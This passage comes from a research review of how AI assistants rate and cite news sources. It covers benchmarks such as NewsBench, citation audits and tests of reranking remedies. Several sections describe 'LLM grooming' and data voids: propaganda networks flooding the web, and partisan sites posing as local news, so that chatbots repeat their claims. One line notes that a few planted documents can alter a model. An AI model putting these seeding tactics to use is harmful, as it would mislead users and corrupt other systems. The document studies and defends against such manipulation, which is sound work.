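The models agreed most with the experts and, among voters, with Democrats. Wenzel Neves and colleagues suggest that models may look left-leaning because they follow expert opinion, which is closer to the left's. The figures for Independents don't fit this explanation well. The experts agreed slightly more with Independents than with Democrats, so a model that simply followed the experts should have done the same, but the models hardly agreed with Independents at all. However, the models answered on a different scale for each comparison, which may explain some of the discrepancy.

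The correlations with expert ratings are far higher than the 0.50 that Yang and Menczer found. One likely reason is that all 47 outlets were prominent enough to appear in national surveys, so the models' training data probably included a lot about them. Another likely reason is that the training data included the ratings. GPT-OSS 120B mentioned a rating service in 1.8% of its explanations, and Llama 3.3 did so occasionally. A model can match ratings it was trained on without being able to judge a new outlet.

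Researchers have to find their own experts to rate outlets that the American services barely cover. *Evaluating Credibility and Political Bias in LLMs for News Outlets in Bangladesh* (Prama and Islam, 2025) asked 32 people from journalism and media studies, mostly aged 18 to 29, to rate the country's 20 most popular outlets. Nine models' ratings correlated with the panel's at 0.45 on average and with each other's at 0.72, much like the American results. With only 20 outlets, though, a measured correlation of 0.45 for a single model is compatible with a true correlation anywhere from almost 0 to about 0.74.

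Prama and Islam also report that most of the models favoured outlets linked to the Awami League, with credibility ratings about 1.5 times those of outlets linked to its rival, the Bangladesh Nationalist Party (BNP). The panel's labels can't be used to confirm this, because the panel's majority vote classed 19 outlets as independent, one as close to the Awami League and none as close to the BNP. Gemini 1.5 Flash, the model that best matched these labels, called every outlet independent.

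### NewsBench: grading whole answers

A user also needs to know whether an answer built on good sources is correct. *NewsBench* (Wilde, Fisher and colleagues, 2026) grades the sources, factual claims and neutrality of chatbots' answers about politics and current events. The benchmark comes from Forum AI, an organisation that evaluates AI systems. About half of its 3,135 prompts come from online discussions, and the rest were written by experts or generated to fill gaps. Forum AI replaces about 500 prompts each month.

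Senior journalists, policy experts and intelligence professionals set the standards. Other specialists applied them to sample answers, and a senior expert settled their disagreements. The team then adjusted AI judges to match the experts' labels as closely as possible, and tested them on new examples.

For each source that an answer cites, the rubric asks two questions:

- What type is it: primary, scholarly, think tank, journalistic, commercial or informal?
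- Is it a media outlet whose editorial independence is compromised by state control? The rubric flags RT, Xinhua and Al Jazeera, for example, but not the BBC or Deutsche Welle, which receive public money but are editorially independent.

A formula turns the answers into a score from 0 to 100. Wilde and colleagues do not publish the formula, so outsiders can't tell how many points a source loses for being a think tank rather than a newspaper, or for being flagged for state control.

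To check facts, the system splits each answer into claims, and an AI judge that can search the web marks each claim true or false. The experts marked a claim false only if clear evidence contradicted it, and gave ambiguous claims the benefit of the doubt.

The standard for neutrality depends on the prompt. An answer should correct a false premise in the question without overcorrecting, and the model should argue for one side when a user asks it to. The full decision procedure is proprietary.

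The table compares how well experts agreed with each other (Krippendorff's alpha) with how well the AI judges matched the final expert labels (F1, averaged over the categories):

| Judgment | Experts' agreement | AI judge's F1 | Model used as judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source type | 0.83 | 0.75 | GPT-5.2 |
| State control | 0.69 | 0.95 | GPT-5.2 |
| Truth of a claim | 0.39 | 0.69 | GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.5 |
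| Neutrality | 0.72 | 0.85 | Claude Opus 4.6 |
| Direction of political lean | 0.65 | 0.73 | GPT-5.4 |

Experts agreed least about whether claims were true, mostly because they differed on how strictly to read them. For instance, experts could reasonably differ on how much evidence "most" requires in the claim that most states openly say the UN Security Council has a serious legitimacy problem. Source type is easier to agree on because experts often only need to recognise a newspaper or a journal. High agreement on source type doesn't mean that it predicts accuracy.

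### Good sources, false claims

Wilde and colleagues tested four models in May 2026, with web search available:

| Model | Source score | Answers with no false claims | Claims per answer | False claims | Neutral answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 81.5 | 58.9% | 17.0 | 4.30% | 82.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 78.8 | 75.4% | 11.5 | 3.07% | 83.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 74.3 | 91.1% | 13.9 | 0.85% | 74.8% |
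| Grok 4.3 | 73.7 | 57.1% | 19.0 | 3.62% | 70.1% |

Claude Opus 4.7 cited the best sources, but about four in ten of its answers contained at least one false claim. GPT-5.5 had a lower source score and far fewer false claims. A model with a good source score can therefore still give incorrect answers. The results don't show that better sources go with more errors, because four models are too few and Grok did worst on both measures.

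The scoring method makes this less surprising. The source score depends on what kind of source a model cites, not on whether the source supports the sentence next to it. A model can misread an official report or add a claim from memory and still get full credit for the citation. The score doesn't yet penalise invented sources, so a made-up journal article could count as scholarly. The source score excludes answers that cite nothing, but the factual results include them.

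Length also affects the share of answers without a false claim. More than 95% of Claude's claims passed, but it made 17 per answer. If each claim independently had a 4.3% chance of being false, an answer with 17 claims would have no false claims 47% of the time, and one with Gemini's 11.5 claims would have none 60% of the time. Claude's actual figure is above 47%, probably because false claims cluster in certain answers. Length doesn't explain GPT-5.5's lead over Gemini, because GPT-5.5 made more claims per answer and a much smaller share of them were false.

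The factual judge's mistakes make these figures uncertain. It tended to reject claims that experts had accepted. A senior fact-checker reviewed over 200 such cases and found that the judge was right, or had identified a real ambiguity, in 60% of them. Counting these cases, Wilde and colleagues estimate that about 85% of its "false" verdicts were correct or defensible.

The published averages imply that the judge rejected about 27% of the test claims that experts considered true. In the main evaluation, it rejected fewer than 5% of each model's claims. The test claims must therefore have been much harder than typical ones, and the judge's error rate on them can't be used to correct the main results. Small differences, such as the one between Claude's and Grok's false-claim rates, may not be real. The gap between GPT-5.5 and the other models is much larger, but its size depends on whether the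 judge treats all four models alike.

Among answers that failed the neutrality test and had a clear direction, left-leaning ones outnumbered right-leaning ones by 15.5 to 1 for GPT-5.5, 12.7 to 1 for Claude and 4.9 to 1 for Gemini. For Grok, right-leaning answers outnumbered left-leaning ones by 4.2 to 1. These ratios leave out the 70% to 83% of answers that passed, so they show which way the failures leaned but not how often a user would see one.

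### Biases of AI judges

GPT-5.5 made the fewest false claims, but it was also part of the judge that checked them. A judge could favour its own model's answers because of their style, or because it shares the model's mistakes and accepts false claims it would have made itself. The second problem is more worrying in a factual test, though searching the web should reduce it.

The other results don't suggest a general bias towards the judge's own family. GPT-5.2 judged the sources and placed GPT-5.5 third, while a Claude model judged neutrality and placed Gemini slightly ahead of Claude. But a judge could rate sources fairly and still make the same factual errors as other models in its family. Wilde and colleagues validated the judges on answers from several developers' models, and an average across those models can hide leniency towards one. Separate figures for the judge's error rate on each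 model's answers, or a second round of grading by another developer's model, would show whether GPT-5.5's lead depends on the judge.

Żatuchin's reanalysis suggests that the preference for machine-written text is mostly shared across models, so using a judge from another company would do little to make comparisons between human and machine writing fair.

When a judge compares two answers, their order can affect the verdict. Suppose two models' answers are equally good, but the judge picks the first one shown 60% of the time. If a tester always puts the new model's answer first, the new model will appear to win 60 to 40. Showing each pair in both orders brings the result back to 50 to 50, and the share of verdicts that change with the order shows how strong the effect is. NewsBench avoids this problem by grading each answer separately. Loru and colleagues also had their models rate one site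 at a time, so that other sites wouldn't affect the rating, and gave the agents their criteria in random order.

An answer's length can bias a judge for or against it. A judge that compares whole answers may favor a longer one because it seems thorough, as human raters often do. A judge that checks every claim penalizes longer answers if one false claim fails the whole answer, because they contain more claims that could be false. Also reporting the percentage of claims that are false, as NewsBench does, removes most of that penalty, but a model can still lower its percentage by padding an answer with obviously true claims.

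Telling an AI judge who wrote a text can also change its rating. Germani and Spitale found that models rated the same statement differently when the author's nationality was named, so a judge that grades only an answer's content should not be told who wrote it. A judge that rates sources needs the publisher's identity, because that is part of what it assesses.

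## Audits of the sources that AI assistants cite

Researchers audit a deployed assistant by sending it questions, collecting the links in its answers and checking the pages behind them. Some use broad sets of questions to measure how often assistants cite poor sources in general. Others ask only about contested subjects, such as the war in Ukraine or a close election, where people have a motive to mislead. These narrower audits often find higher rates of poor sources, but those rates apply to a small part of what people ask.

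### Three ways a citation can fail

A citation is false if the page it points to doesn't exist, or if it credits a passage to the wrong page. It is unsupported if the page exists but doesn't say what the answer says. A page can also support the answer word for word and still be unreliable. Auditors can find many of the false citations by clicking on the links, and the unsupported ones by reading the pages, but to find unreliable pages they have to judge the source.

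The best-known early tests looked mostly at the first two problems. *The Rise of AI Search* (Aral, Li and Zuo, 2026) describes two tests by the Tow Center for Digital Journalism at Columbia University, which asked AI search tools where passages from news articles came from. In 2024, ChatGPT's search tool was confidently wrong in 146 of 200 attempts. In 2025, the center compared eight tools, which gave the wrong source 60% of the time; Grok did so 94% of the time. But users seldom start from a passage and ask who published it, so these rates are weak evidence about the links an assistant attaches to an ordinary answer.

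Later in 2025, the European Broadcasting Union and the BBC had journalists from 22 public broadcasters grade about 3,000 answers to questions about the news. The journalists found serious sourcing problems in 31% of the answers and at least one significant problem of any kind in 45%. Because the assistants were summarising reporting by the journalists' own organisations, the journalists were well informed but also had a stake in the results.

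*Verified Misguidance* (Seo, Jeong and colleagues, May 2026) is a much larger audit that measures all three problems separately. The researchers took 400 questions from each of 28 expert communities on the question-and-answer site Stack Exchange, covering subjects such as medicine, law, programming and personal finance. They put all 11,200 questions to ten models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, xAI and Perplexity, with web search switched on, and downloaded the cited pages. This gave them 761,495 pairs they could evaluate, each made up of a sentence and a cited page.

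Depending on the model, between 2.1% and 15.5% of citations led to pages that would not open, and both Google models were above 14%. Such links are not necessarily made up, since one model cited the US government's climate assessment at an address that the government had shut down months earlier.

An AI judge, GPT-4o-mini, compared each sentence with the page it cited. It judged that in 30.6% of citations, the page did not support the sentence or the sentence seriously distorted the page. Most citations supported their sentences either fully or not at all.

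To judge reliability, the researchers used a table that scores each type of publication for each subject, and specialists in each subject checked the scores. For example, a personal blog is acceptable for a cooking question but not for a medical one. By this standard, 27.1% of the citations came from unsuitable sources. Because the table scores the type of publication rather than the page itself, a careful doctor's blog fails on a medical question, while a badly outdated health ministry page passes.

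Models that did well on one measure often did badly on the other. Claude Haiku had the lowest rate of citations that did not support the sentence citing them (12.3%), but 30.1% of its sources were unsuitable. Only 8.0% of GPT-5's sources were unsuitable, but 42.3% of its citations did not support the sentence.

A statement can be true even if the source cited for it doesn't support it. On a question about vitamin A in fish oil, all ten models reached the same conclusion, so comparing their answers alone would not have shown that their citations differed in quality. Anthropic's models cited the US National Institutes of Health, which supported the conclusion. Perplexity's and Google's models cited marketing blogs, and 80% to 100% of those citations did not support what the models had written.

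Differences between companies accounted for 88% to 96% of the variation in citation quality, and larger models from the same company did little better than smaller ones. Seo and colleagues suspect that the search system behind the model matters more than the model. Consistent with this, Perplexity's reasoning model had far fewer unsupported citations than its standard model (18.0% against 34.1%) but about the same share of unsuitable sources. Better reasoning seems to help a model use sources properly but not find better ones. The study covered only five companies, though, so it can't separate the effect of the search system from that of other differences between them.

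As with false claims in NewsBench, a low rate of flawed citations can still affect many answers, because each answer contains several citations. Claude Sonnet averaged 12.7 citations per answer, and although 13.1% of its citations were unsupported, 62.9% of its answers contained at least one unsupported citation. When all kinds of failure are included, 71.3% to 96.1% of answers had at least one flawed citation, depending on the model.

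Seo and colleagues could download only 58.3% of the distinct addresses, and forums were especially likely to block the downloads. They therefore call their failure rates lower bounds. This is convincing for the rate of unsuitable sources, since many of the missing pages were forum posts, but less so for the rate of unsupported sentences, because nobody knows how faithfully the models used the missing pages. The researchers also deliberately chose questions from fields where companies have something to sell, so the rates may be quite different for questions about football or films.

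### AI search and ordinary search

An AI search tool's failure rate is easier to interpret next to the rate for ordinary search, which also returns many bad pages. Zhang, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Source Coverage and Citation Bias in LLM-based vs. Traditional Search Engines*, sent 55,936 queries to six AI search tools and to Google and Bing. The queries came from US trending topics in July and August 2025, related questions suggested by Google, and a collection of controversial questions.

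Zhang and colleagues found that AI tools gave an average of 4.3 links per answer, compared with 10.3 on the first page of ordinary search results. Grok gave no links in 82% of its answers, and Gemini gave none in 38%. Of all the websites that came up, 37% appeared only in AI answers and 38% appeared in both kinds of result. The study covered only the first page of Google and Bing results, so some sites found only in AI answers may appear on later pages.

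One audit used ratings from Media Bias/Fact Check and found that AI search was no more credible than ordinary search. But the ratings covered only 9% to 29% of the websites each engine linked to, and a few sites dominated the matches. Wikipedia made up 32% of the rated citations and had a middling score of −0.9 on a scale from −10 to 10. Gemini relied on it most, for 41% of its rated citations, and had the lowest credibility score. Bing scored highest, largely because 28% of its rated links went to bing.com, which had a score of 6.3. The ranking therefore depends heavily on how one service rates an encyclopedia and a search engine, neither of which is a news outlet.

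Aral and colleagues compared ordinary Google results with AI Overviews, the summaries that Google places above them. They sent 11,372 English queries from simulated locations in up to 243 countries, in 2024 and again in 2025, and collected 2.8 million sets of results. AI Overviews cited significantly more low-credibility sources than ordinary results did. Here too, most sources had no rating. Media Bias/Fact Check covered 18.7% of the websites in AI Overviews and 20.8% of those in ordinary results.

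The researchers also counted sources with medium credibility as "low". Since that service deducts credibility points for distance from the political centre, some of these sources may be accurate but partisan. The AI Overviews cited more right-leaning and centrist sites than ordinary search, and fewer left-leaning ones, so it is hard to tell how much the deduction affected the result.

AI search products differ in how popular their cited sites are, and the two studies tested different products. Aral and colleagues found that AI Overviews favour the thousand most visited websites, while Zhang and colleagues report that AI tools other than ChatGPT tend to cite less popular sites than Google does. In the second study, the typical site that ChatGPT cited was the 713th most popular on the web, close to ordinary Google's 746th, while the typical site for Copilot was 3,912th.

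Findings about political lean also depend on the comparison. In the study by Zhang and colleagues, all eight engines leaned left on average, including ordinary Google and Bing. Someone auditing only the AI tools could have attributed to them a lean that ordinary search results for those queries also had.

### Machine-written pages

Assistants also cite pages that other models wrote. For *Synthetic Sources?* (2026), Allaham and Diakopoulos collected 712 questions that people had asked AI search tools about politics, health and the environment, and entered them into the public websites of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity. The answers cited 26,266 different pages. The researchers could extract the text of 73% of these pages, and ran it through Pangram, a program that detects machine-written text.

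Pangram classed about 16% of the pages as machine-written. The share was 27.8% for Copilot, 14.7% for Gemini, 9.4% for Perplexity and 7.3% for ChatGPT. Most of these pages came from obscure websites. The 25 most cited sites supplied almost a quarter of all citations but only 2.9% of the machine-written pages.

The detector made no mistakes on 200 human texts and 200 machine texts that the researchers had prepared, but it missed 31% of 105 articles from sites that journalists had identified as machine-written. If it missed the same share of machine-written pages among those cited and raised no false alarms, the true share of cited pages that were machine-written would be about 0.16 / 0.69 = 23%. This correction is rough because some of the 105 articles may have had human authors.

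Visokay and colleagues estimated that about 24% of web pages contain machine-written or machine-edited passages. Even if 23% of the pages that assistants cite were machine-written, that wouldn't show a preference for them, because assistants may cite such pages roughly as often as they come across them. The comparison is rough because the two studies define machine-written text differently.

The detector also can't measure a page's accuracy. Some of the flagged pages were on PubMed Central, the US government's archive of medical papers, where a researcher may have used a chatbot to polish the English. Others came from Factually, a site that calls itself an AI-powered research tool and says on its homepage that it is not perfect. When an assistant cites a page like that, a reader may take one model's answer as confirmation of another's.

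### Russian state sources and the language of the question

NATO's Strategic Communications Centre of Excellence in Riga studied assistants during Latvia's parliamentary election of 2026. About a third of Latvia's people speak Russian at home, and Russia has long tried to influence them. Bergmanis-Korāts, Tampere and Fillies (2026), in *LLM grooming, measured*, analysed 18,263 answers from Claude, Gemini, OpenAI's search tool and Google's AI Overviews, and counted how many cited a source that a hostile state owns or influences:

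| Language of the answer | Answers citing a hostile-state source |
|---|---|
| Russian | 34.6% |
| English | 9.8% |
| Latvian | 4.0% |

Several findings count against the suspicion that Russia had targeted the election. The share of such answers did not rise before the vote. The Pravda network, a group of covert Russian propaganda sites, accounted for only 1% of the hostile-state citations, while openly Russian state media and institutions dominated. For Sweden's election of the same year, 20.9% of Russian-language answers cited hostile-state sources, although Sweden has a much smaller Russian-speaking population than Latvia. Bergmanis-Korāts and colleagues conclude that the differences come mainly from how the assistants search, and that Latvia's Russian-language media strengthened the effect.

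This pattern could arise without anyone manipulating the assistant. An assistant that receives a question in Russian probably searches mostly Russian-language pages, and state outlets publish a large share of those. The earlier finding that state media supply more of the training text in languages with few web pages has a similar explanation.

The answers were generally factual, so the study's percentages measure exposure to certain sources rather than to falsehoods. But the answers rarely mentioned that a source was state-affiliated, so readers usually had to know already that TASS, for example, is the Russian state news agency to allow for its interests.

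In October 2025, by contrast, the Institute for Strategic Dialogue (ISD), a think tank, had found in *Talking Points* that the language of a question had little effect on how often chatbots cited sources attributed to the Russian state. ISD asked ChatGPT, Gemini, Grok and DeepSeek about the war in Ukraine in English, Spanish, French, German and Italian. Almost a fifth of all answers cited such sources, including 12 of 60 each in Spanish and Italian, and 9 of 60 each in German and French.

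The two results are compatible, because none of ISD's five languages was Russian. ISD also had too few answers in each language to rule out a moderate effect. The 5-point difference between 12 and 9 out of 60 is consistent with a true difference of almost 19 points.

The wording of the question mattered more. The Ukrainian site Odessa Journal reported that just over 10% of answers to ISD's neutral questions referred to these sources, compared with about 25% for its "malicious" questions, which tried to draw out a pro-Russian answer. A loaded question may contain phrases that propaganda sites use, so a search for those phrases will tend to find those sites.

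### Data voids in practice

*Russia benefitting from Data Voids to influence LLMs* (2026), a brief from the Global Disinformation Index, describes a test that used only data voids. The researchers looked for claims that Kremlin-aligned sites promote and mainstream outlets hardly mention, asked Claude Sonnet 5 and Mistral Large about them, and scored 128 answers from each model.

Claude repeated the contested or false claim in 70% of its answers and Mistral in 71%. On that measure, the two are equally bad. The brief also reports how the models presented the claims they repeated, which allows a fuller comparison. As shares of all 128 answers, the results are approximately:

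| What the answer did | Claude Sonnet 5 | Mistral Large |
|---|---|---|
| Did not repeat the claim | 30% | 29% |
| Repeated it with a warning or a rebuttal | 42% | 14% |
| Repeated it without judging it | 8% | 23% |
| Presented it as true | 20% | 34% |

One question was whether Russia had taken control of Volnoye, a village in Ukraine. GDI says that it had not. Mistral said in one answer that it had. Claude attributed the claim to Russia's Ministry of Defence and added that it had found reports only from Russian state media and no independent confirmation. Both answers count towards the 70% figures, but readers of Claude's answer learn the useful fact that only one side has made the claim.

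Mistral's answers also varied. When the researchers asked about Volnoye eight times, the replies ranged from a statement that there was no evidence for the claim to a flat assertion that it was true. An auditor who asks each question once may therefore record a result that the next user won't see. Repeating a question measures this variation but doesn't add new subjects. If GDI asked every question eight times, the 128 answers would cover only 16 claims.

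The test also showed that counting only links would miss some of the sources an assistant uses. Claude searched the web in two ways, and only one of them produced citations, so GDI had to read the text of Claude's answers to see which sources it had used.

People rarely ask about claims with little mainstream coverage, and assistants do much better when reliable coverage exists. In August 2026, the US broadcaster NPR and NewsGuard tested six chatbots and four search engines with 30 questions based on false stories from Russia, China and Iran. One question was why Ukraine had bombed a famous monastery in Kyiv, but it was Russia that had shelled it (Abu-Fadel, 2026, *AI chatbots beat search engines at spotting foreign propaganda, NPR test finds*). Huo (2026), in *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda*, reports that the chatbots mostly debunked the stories and repeated fewer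 of them uncritically than the search engines did. The AI summaries above search results did worse than the chatbots.

Fact-checkers and newspapers eventually cover many false stories, which can close a void, but models can still give misinformation afterwards. The British fact-checking charity Full Fact (2026) asked several models about fake images and false claims, and got misinformation both before and after it published articles about them. A model may not search for the new article, or may find it and give it too little weight.

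### Seeding the web for chatbots

Some propagandists may be deliberately flooding the web with false claims so that chatbots will repeat them, a tactic called "LLM grooming". A chatbot can pick up the claims in training or through a web search. The main example is the Pravda network. EUvsDisinfo, the European Union's project against Russian disinformation, notes that the French agency Viginum exposed the network in February 2024 and called it Portal Kombat.

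A year later, the American Sunlight Project, a US research group, investigated the network again. According to the Russian-affairs site Riddle, the network's sites publish about three million articles a year in many languages, almost all copied from pro-government Russian blogs and media, and have almost no human readers. The researchers concluded that the network exists mainly to feed propaganda into AI systems.

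That reading is plausible, but the lack of readers doesn't prove it. The operators might be trying to influence search rankings, or to publish enough articles to impress whoever pays them. Whatever their aim, it is harder to determine whether the method works.

Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, tested how chatbots respond to questions based on Kremlin-linked claims and found little evidence of manipulation ("grooming"). The chatbots sometimes referred to Kremlin-linked disinformation sites, which the researchers attribute to data voids instead. They describe their analysis as small.

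In *AI and Data Voids*, Sadeghi (2025) argues that Russia, China and Iran plant falsehoods and that chatbots absorb them through gaps in online information. Alyukov and colleagues agree with her on the mechanism and differ mainly on whether propagandists target the gaps. Both explanations can be true, because a propagandist can create a gap by inventing an event, and for a while the only pages about it will be the propagandist's. GDI makes this point about Volnoye.

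NewsGuard's *Two Data Filters Appear Able to Protect LLMs from Russian Infection* gives an example in which the Pravda network's content did reach chatbots' answers. The network had spread the claim that the German chancellor, Friedrich Merz, staged drone incidents at airports to build support for military spending. Several leading chatbots told NewsGuard's analysts that this was true and cited the network's articles.

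Such cases appear to be rare in the Latvian study. If answers that cite hostile-state sources usually cite one or two of them, and 1% of those citations go to the Pravda network, then roughly one Russian-language answer in 150 to 300 would cite the network. For most users, openly state-run media are a far more common source of Russian material.

That study also complicates the data-void explanation, because hostile-state sources appeared most often on well-documented subjects. But a subject may be well documented in Latvian and English and still have little independent coverage in Russian. The void would then depend on the language, and an assistant could avoid it by searching in more than one language.

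Counting citations can't show how well planted pages influence a model through its training data, because a model that learned a false claim from those pages could repeat it without citing anything. Experiments have shown that a fairly small number of planted documents can change a model's behaviour.

### Political sites that look like local news

Local politics has many data voids because local newspapers have closed and few reporters cover a typical US House race. In September 2026, NewsGuard published an audit of seven chatbots' answers about the midterm elections. According to Novaknown's *Election Chatbots Cited Partisan News Sites* (2026), 48.2% of the 168 answers cited at least one partisan site made to look like a local news outlet, and only one answer identified such a site as partisan.

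NPR found much the same with a different set of sites when it asked ChatGPT about competitive House races, according to Bot Mutiny's *ChatGPT Cited Sites Posing as Local News, NPR Finds* (2026). ChatGPT cited a network of sites that promote Democratic candidates in 19 answers, about half of the total. When NPR asked which candidates in a Michigan district cared about affordability, ChatGPT put the Democrat Sean McCann first and cited the *Kalamazoo Beacon*, whose 16 published stories were all about McCann. NPR could not find out who runs the sites.

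The *Beacon* labels its stories as news articles in its source code, where search programs can read the label but most visitors never see it. This shows how easily a site can acquire the outward signs of a newspaper. The operators may not have had chatbots in mind, since ordinary search engines use such labels too. But an assistant that looks for a page about a candidate's position will find one that matches the question very closely, and the experiments by Wan and colleagues suggest that models favor such pages.

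A site that covers only one candidate gives an assistant plenty of material about that candidate and none about the opponent. The stories may well be accurate, though, and McCann may have the most detailed published plan on affordability, as ChatGPT said.

Neither result means that chatbots cite such sites in half of all political answers. NPR asked about competitive races, the ones the network targets, and its roughly 40 answers give a margin of error of about 16 percentage points. NewsGuard's 168 answers give a smaller margin, but they cover only 24 questions if all seven chatbots answered the same ones.

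### Why the percentages differ so much

The choice of questions probably explains most of the difference between the audits' results. NewsGuard took part in both the August test, in which chatbots mostly did well, and the September audit, in which nearly half of the answers cited a partisan lookalike. The August test used international stories that many outlets had covered, while the September audit used races that few outlets had covered. The scoring also differed, since the August test measured only whether chatbots rejected false stories, and the September audit measured only whether they cited partisan lookalikes.

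Small tests with hand-picked questions are especially hard to generalise from. *Experiment* (2025), by the Baltic investigative journalism centre Re:Baltica, put four questions containing Kremlin messages to the free versions of five chatbots. Four of the chatbots cited Russian-funded outlets or sites that spread Kremlin narratives. This shows that such citations are easy to provoke, but not how often they occur. With only four questions per chatbot, the ranking of Gemini as cleanest and Grok as worst could easily be due to chance.

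Audit results also depend heavily on whether citing a source counts as endorsing it. Claude's failure rate in the GDI test is 70% if repeating a claim is enough to count as a failure, and 20% if the answer has to present the claim as true. On a benchmark from the Institute of the Estonian Language, Anthropic's Claude models took the top places among 60 models. According to The Decoder's *How easily can Russian propaganda fool AI models?*, the benchmark scores whether an answer repeats Russian talking points and does not assess citations. Claude models can therefore draw on a lot of state media, quote it with warnings, and still score well for resisting propaganda. Disinformation experts had validated the grader, but it was itself a Claude model, so its scores for other Claude models deserve some caution.

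An auditor may also test something different from what the public uses. Programmers reach models through an interface called an API, which may lack the consumer app's instructions and search tools. In July 2026, the British think tank Demos reported that chatbots were citing an outlet under EU sanctions. Euronews' *AI chatbots citing Russian propaganda sourced from EU-sanctioned outlet* (2026) quotes the companies' objections. OpenAI replied that Demos had used a model that was available only through the API and has since been retired. Mistral distinguished its raw models from its finished assistant. These replies are fair, but they don't show that the consumer products would have done better. Seo and colleagues also used APIs, while Allaham and Diakopoulos used the public websites because earlier research had found differences between the two.

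Some auditors have a commercial interest in the result. NewsGuard sells reliability ratings of news sites, and announced in May 2026 that these now appear in ChatGPT and Gemini responses. Its article on data filters reports that leading chatbots repeated false narratives 20% of the time, while a model protected by NewsGuard's own product repeated none. GDI proposes exclusion lists as a partial solution and has supplied them to advertisers. Their findings may still be accurate, and NPR, which sells no ratings, got a rate close to NewsGuard's for lookalike sites. But a company that sells a remedy has a reason to choose questions that assistants answer badly, so readers need to see the full list of questions and how the company chose them.

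With these differences in mind, the main results fall roughly into estimates of everyday exposure and measures of vulnerability:

| Audit | What it counted | Result | What the figure estimates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seo and colleagues | Citations that don't support the sentence | 30.6% of citations | Exposure, for people seeking expert advice |
| Allaham and Diakopoulos | Machine-written pages | About 16% of cited pages | Exposure, for politics, health and the environment |
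| Bergmanis-Korāts and colleagues | Hostile-state sources | 4.0% to 34.6% of answers, by language | Exposure, for voters asking about the election |
| ISD | Russian state-attributed sources | About 10% (neutral) to 25% (malicious) | Exposure for neutral questions, vulnerability for malicious ones |
| Novaknown, on NewsGuard | Partisan sites that look like local news | 48.2% of answers | Vulnerability |
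| GDI | Repeating a contested or false claim | 70% and 71% of answers | Vulnerability |

Even the exposure figures are approximate. Seo and colleagues gave each of their 28 communities equal weight, although far more people ask about programming than about some other subjects. Researchers also usually start a fresh session, while a regular user's earlier conversations may influence what the assistant looks up.

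GDI's test measures how often assistants present a claim as true when only state-aligned sites have covered it. To estimate how often users encounter this error, we would also need to know how often they ask about such claims. If one question in 2,000 concerned such a claim, and an assistant made the error 20% to 34% of the time, as in GDI's test, only 0.010% to 0.017% of its answers would contain it. But an assistant that answers a billion questions a day would still make the error 100,000 to 170,000 times daily.

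The figure of one in 2,000 is invented, and outsiders can't replace it with a real one because only the companies can see what their users ask. Aral and colleagues want the companies to publish quarterly statistics, broken down by country and subject, on how often AI summaries appear, which kinds of site they cite and how often they are wrong.

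## Tests of remedies for unreliable sources

Developers can keep an unreliable page out of the search results, rank it lower, give it less weight in the answer, or train the model to decline to answer when the evidence is poor. They can also leave the page in and show readers where the answer came from. Researchers have tested all of these remedies, mostly on a small scale.

### Ranking pages by type of source

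Retrieval systems usually rank pages by similarity, a number for how closely a page's content matches the question. A health hoax can match a question as well as a clinical guideline does. Koganti and Garrido-Lestache Belinchon (2026), in *Source-Aware Reranking for Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, tested a simple correction, which multiplies the similarity by a fixed weight (a "reliability prior") for the type of source:

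score = similarity × reliability weight

To select five pages, the system fetches the 15 most similar ones and reorders them by this score. Suppose someone asks whether a vaccine is safe during pregnancy. The similarities below are invented, and the weights are the researchers' own:

| Page | Similarity | Weight | Score | New rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI-written post | 0.90 | 0.30 | 0.27 | 5 |
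| Page of unknown type | 0.85 | 0.35 | 0.30 | 4 |
| Blog | 0.80 | 0.50 | 0.40 | 3 |
| Government page | 0.70 | 0.90 | 0.63 | 1 |
| Peer-reviewed study | 0.65 | 0.95 | 0.62 | 2 |

The weights are so far apart that they work almost like a filter. A page of unknown type that matches the question perfectly scores 0.35, so a government page with a similarity of only 0.39 outranks it. In a data void, every page on the subject may be of the same type, in which case they all get the same weight and the ranking doesn't change.

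The test used ten questions and 120 health documents, including ten that the researchers wrote to contain false or misleading medical claims. The share of relevant documents among the top five rose from 0.48 to 0.72. But "relevant" meant on the right topic, not accurate, so the gain presumably arose because most of the on-topic documents in this small collection came from highly weighted types of source.

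The planted documents are the better test, and the method had little effect on them. On average, they took up 1.6 of the top five places before the reordering and 1.4 after it. Their number fell for four questions, stayed the same for four and rose for two. With only ten questions, a difference this small could easily be due to chance.

### Ranking sources by their record

A fixed weight treats all blogs alike. Hwang, Park and colleagues (2024), in *Retrieval-Augmented Generation with Estimation of Source Reliability*, instead estimate how reliable each source is from how often it agrees with the others, as truth discovery does. Their system works as follows:

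1. Write test questions based on claims in the documents.
2. Have a language model answer each question separately from each source's documents, or reply "I don't know" if they contain nothing relevant.
3. Group answers that mean the same thing, and accept the group with the most weight behind it. All sources start with a weight of 1.
4. Set each source's reliability, w, to the share of its answers that match the accepted ones, leaving out the "I don't know" replies.
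5. Change its weight to N × w − 1, where N is the number of sources, and repeat from step 3 until the weights settle.

The formula in step 5 gives zero weight to a source that picks at random among N possible answers, since such a source would be right one time in N.

When a user asks a real question, the system consults sources in order of reliability, starting with the most reliable. It stops once four have returned something relevant, then takes a weighted vote among them. One example question asked when season 8 of the television series *Shameless* would start. Three of six sources had no answer, two gave November 2018 and one gave November 2017. A majority vote picks 2018, which is wrong. The two sources that gave 2018 had estimated reliabilities of 0.26 and 0.32, which give weights of 0.56 and 0.92. The source that gave 2017 had a reliability of 0.89 and a weight of 4.34, so the weighted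 vote picks 2017.

With 1,000 simulated sources, stopping at four reduced the number of model calls per question from 1,000 to about nine, while accuracy fell only from 78.0% to 76.8%. But the simulated sources differed only in how often they were right, so the tests don't measure how well the system works when sites copy from one another, where truth discovery tends to fail.

Hwang and colleagues also tried the method on three real sources, checking their claims against Google News:

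| Source | Claims | Estimated reliability | Actual share true |
|---|---|---|---|
| Politician A | 388 | 0.175 | 0.165 |
| Politician B | 104 | 0.539 | 0.606 |
| An account on X that posts breaking news | 244 | 0.660 | 0.738 |

The estimates are close, but the politicians may be an easy case. The researchers took the claims and verdicts from the fact-checking site PolitiFact, and a news search for one of these claims will probably find articles that report the verdict. Individual judgments were right about 94% of the time for the politicians and 80% for the X account, whose recent posts had less coverage. Hwang and colleagues expect the method to struggle with specialised topics for the same reason. It would also be slow to detect that someone had hacked a reliable account and begun posting falsehoods.

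### Training a model to say it doesn't know

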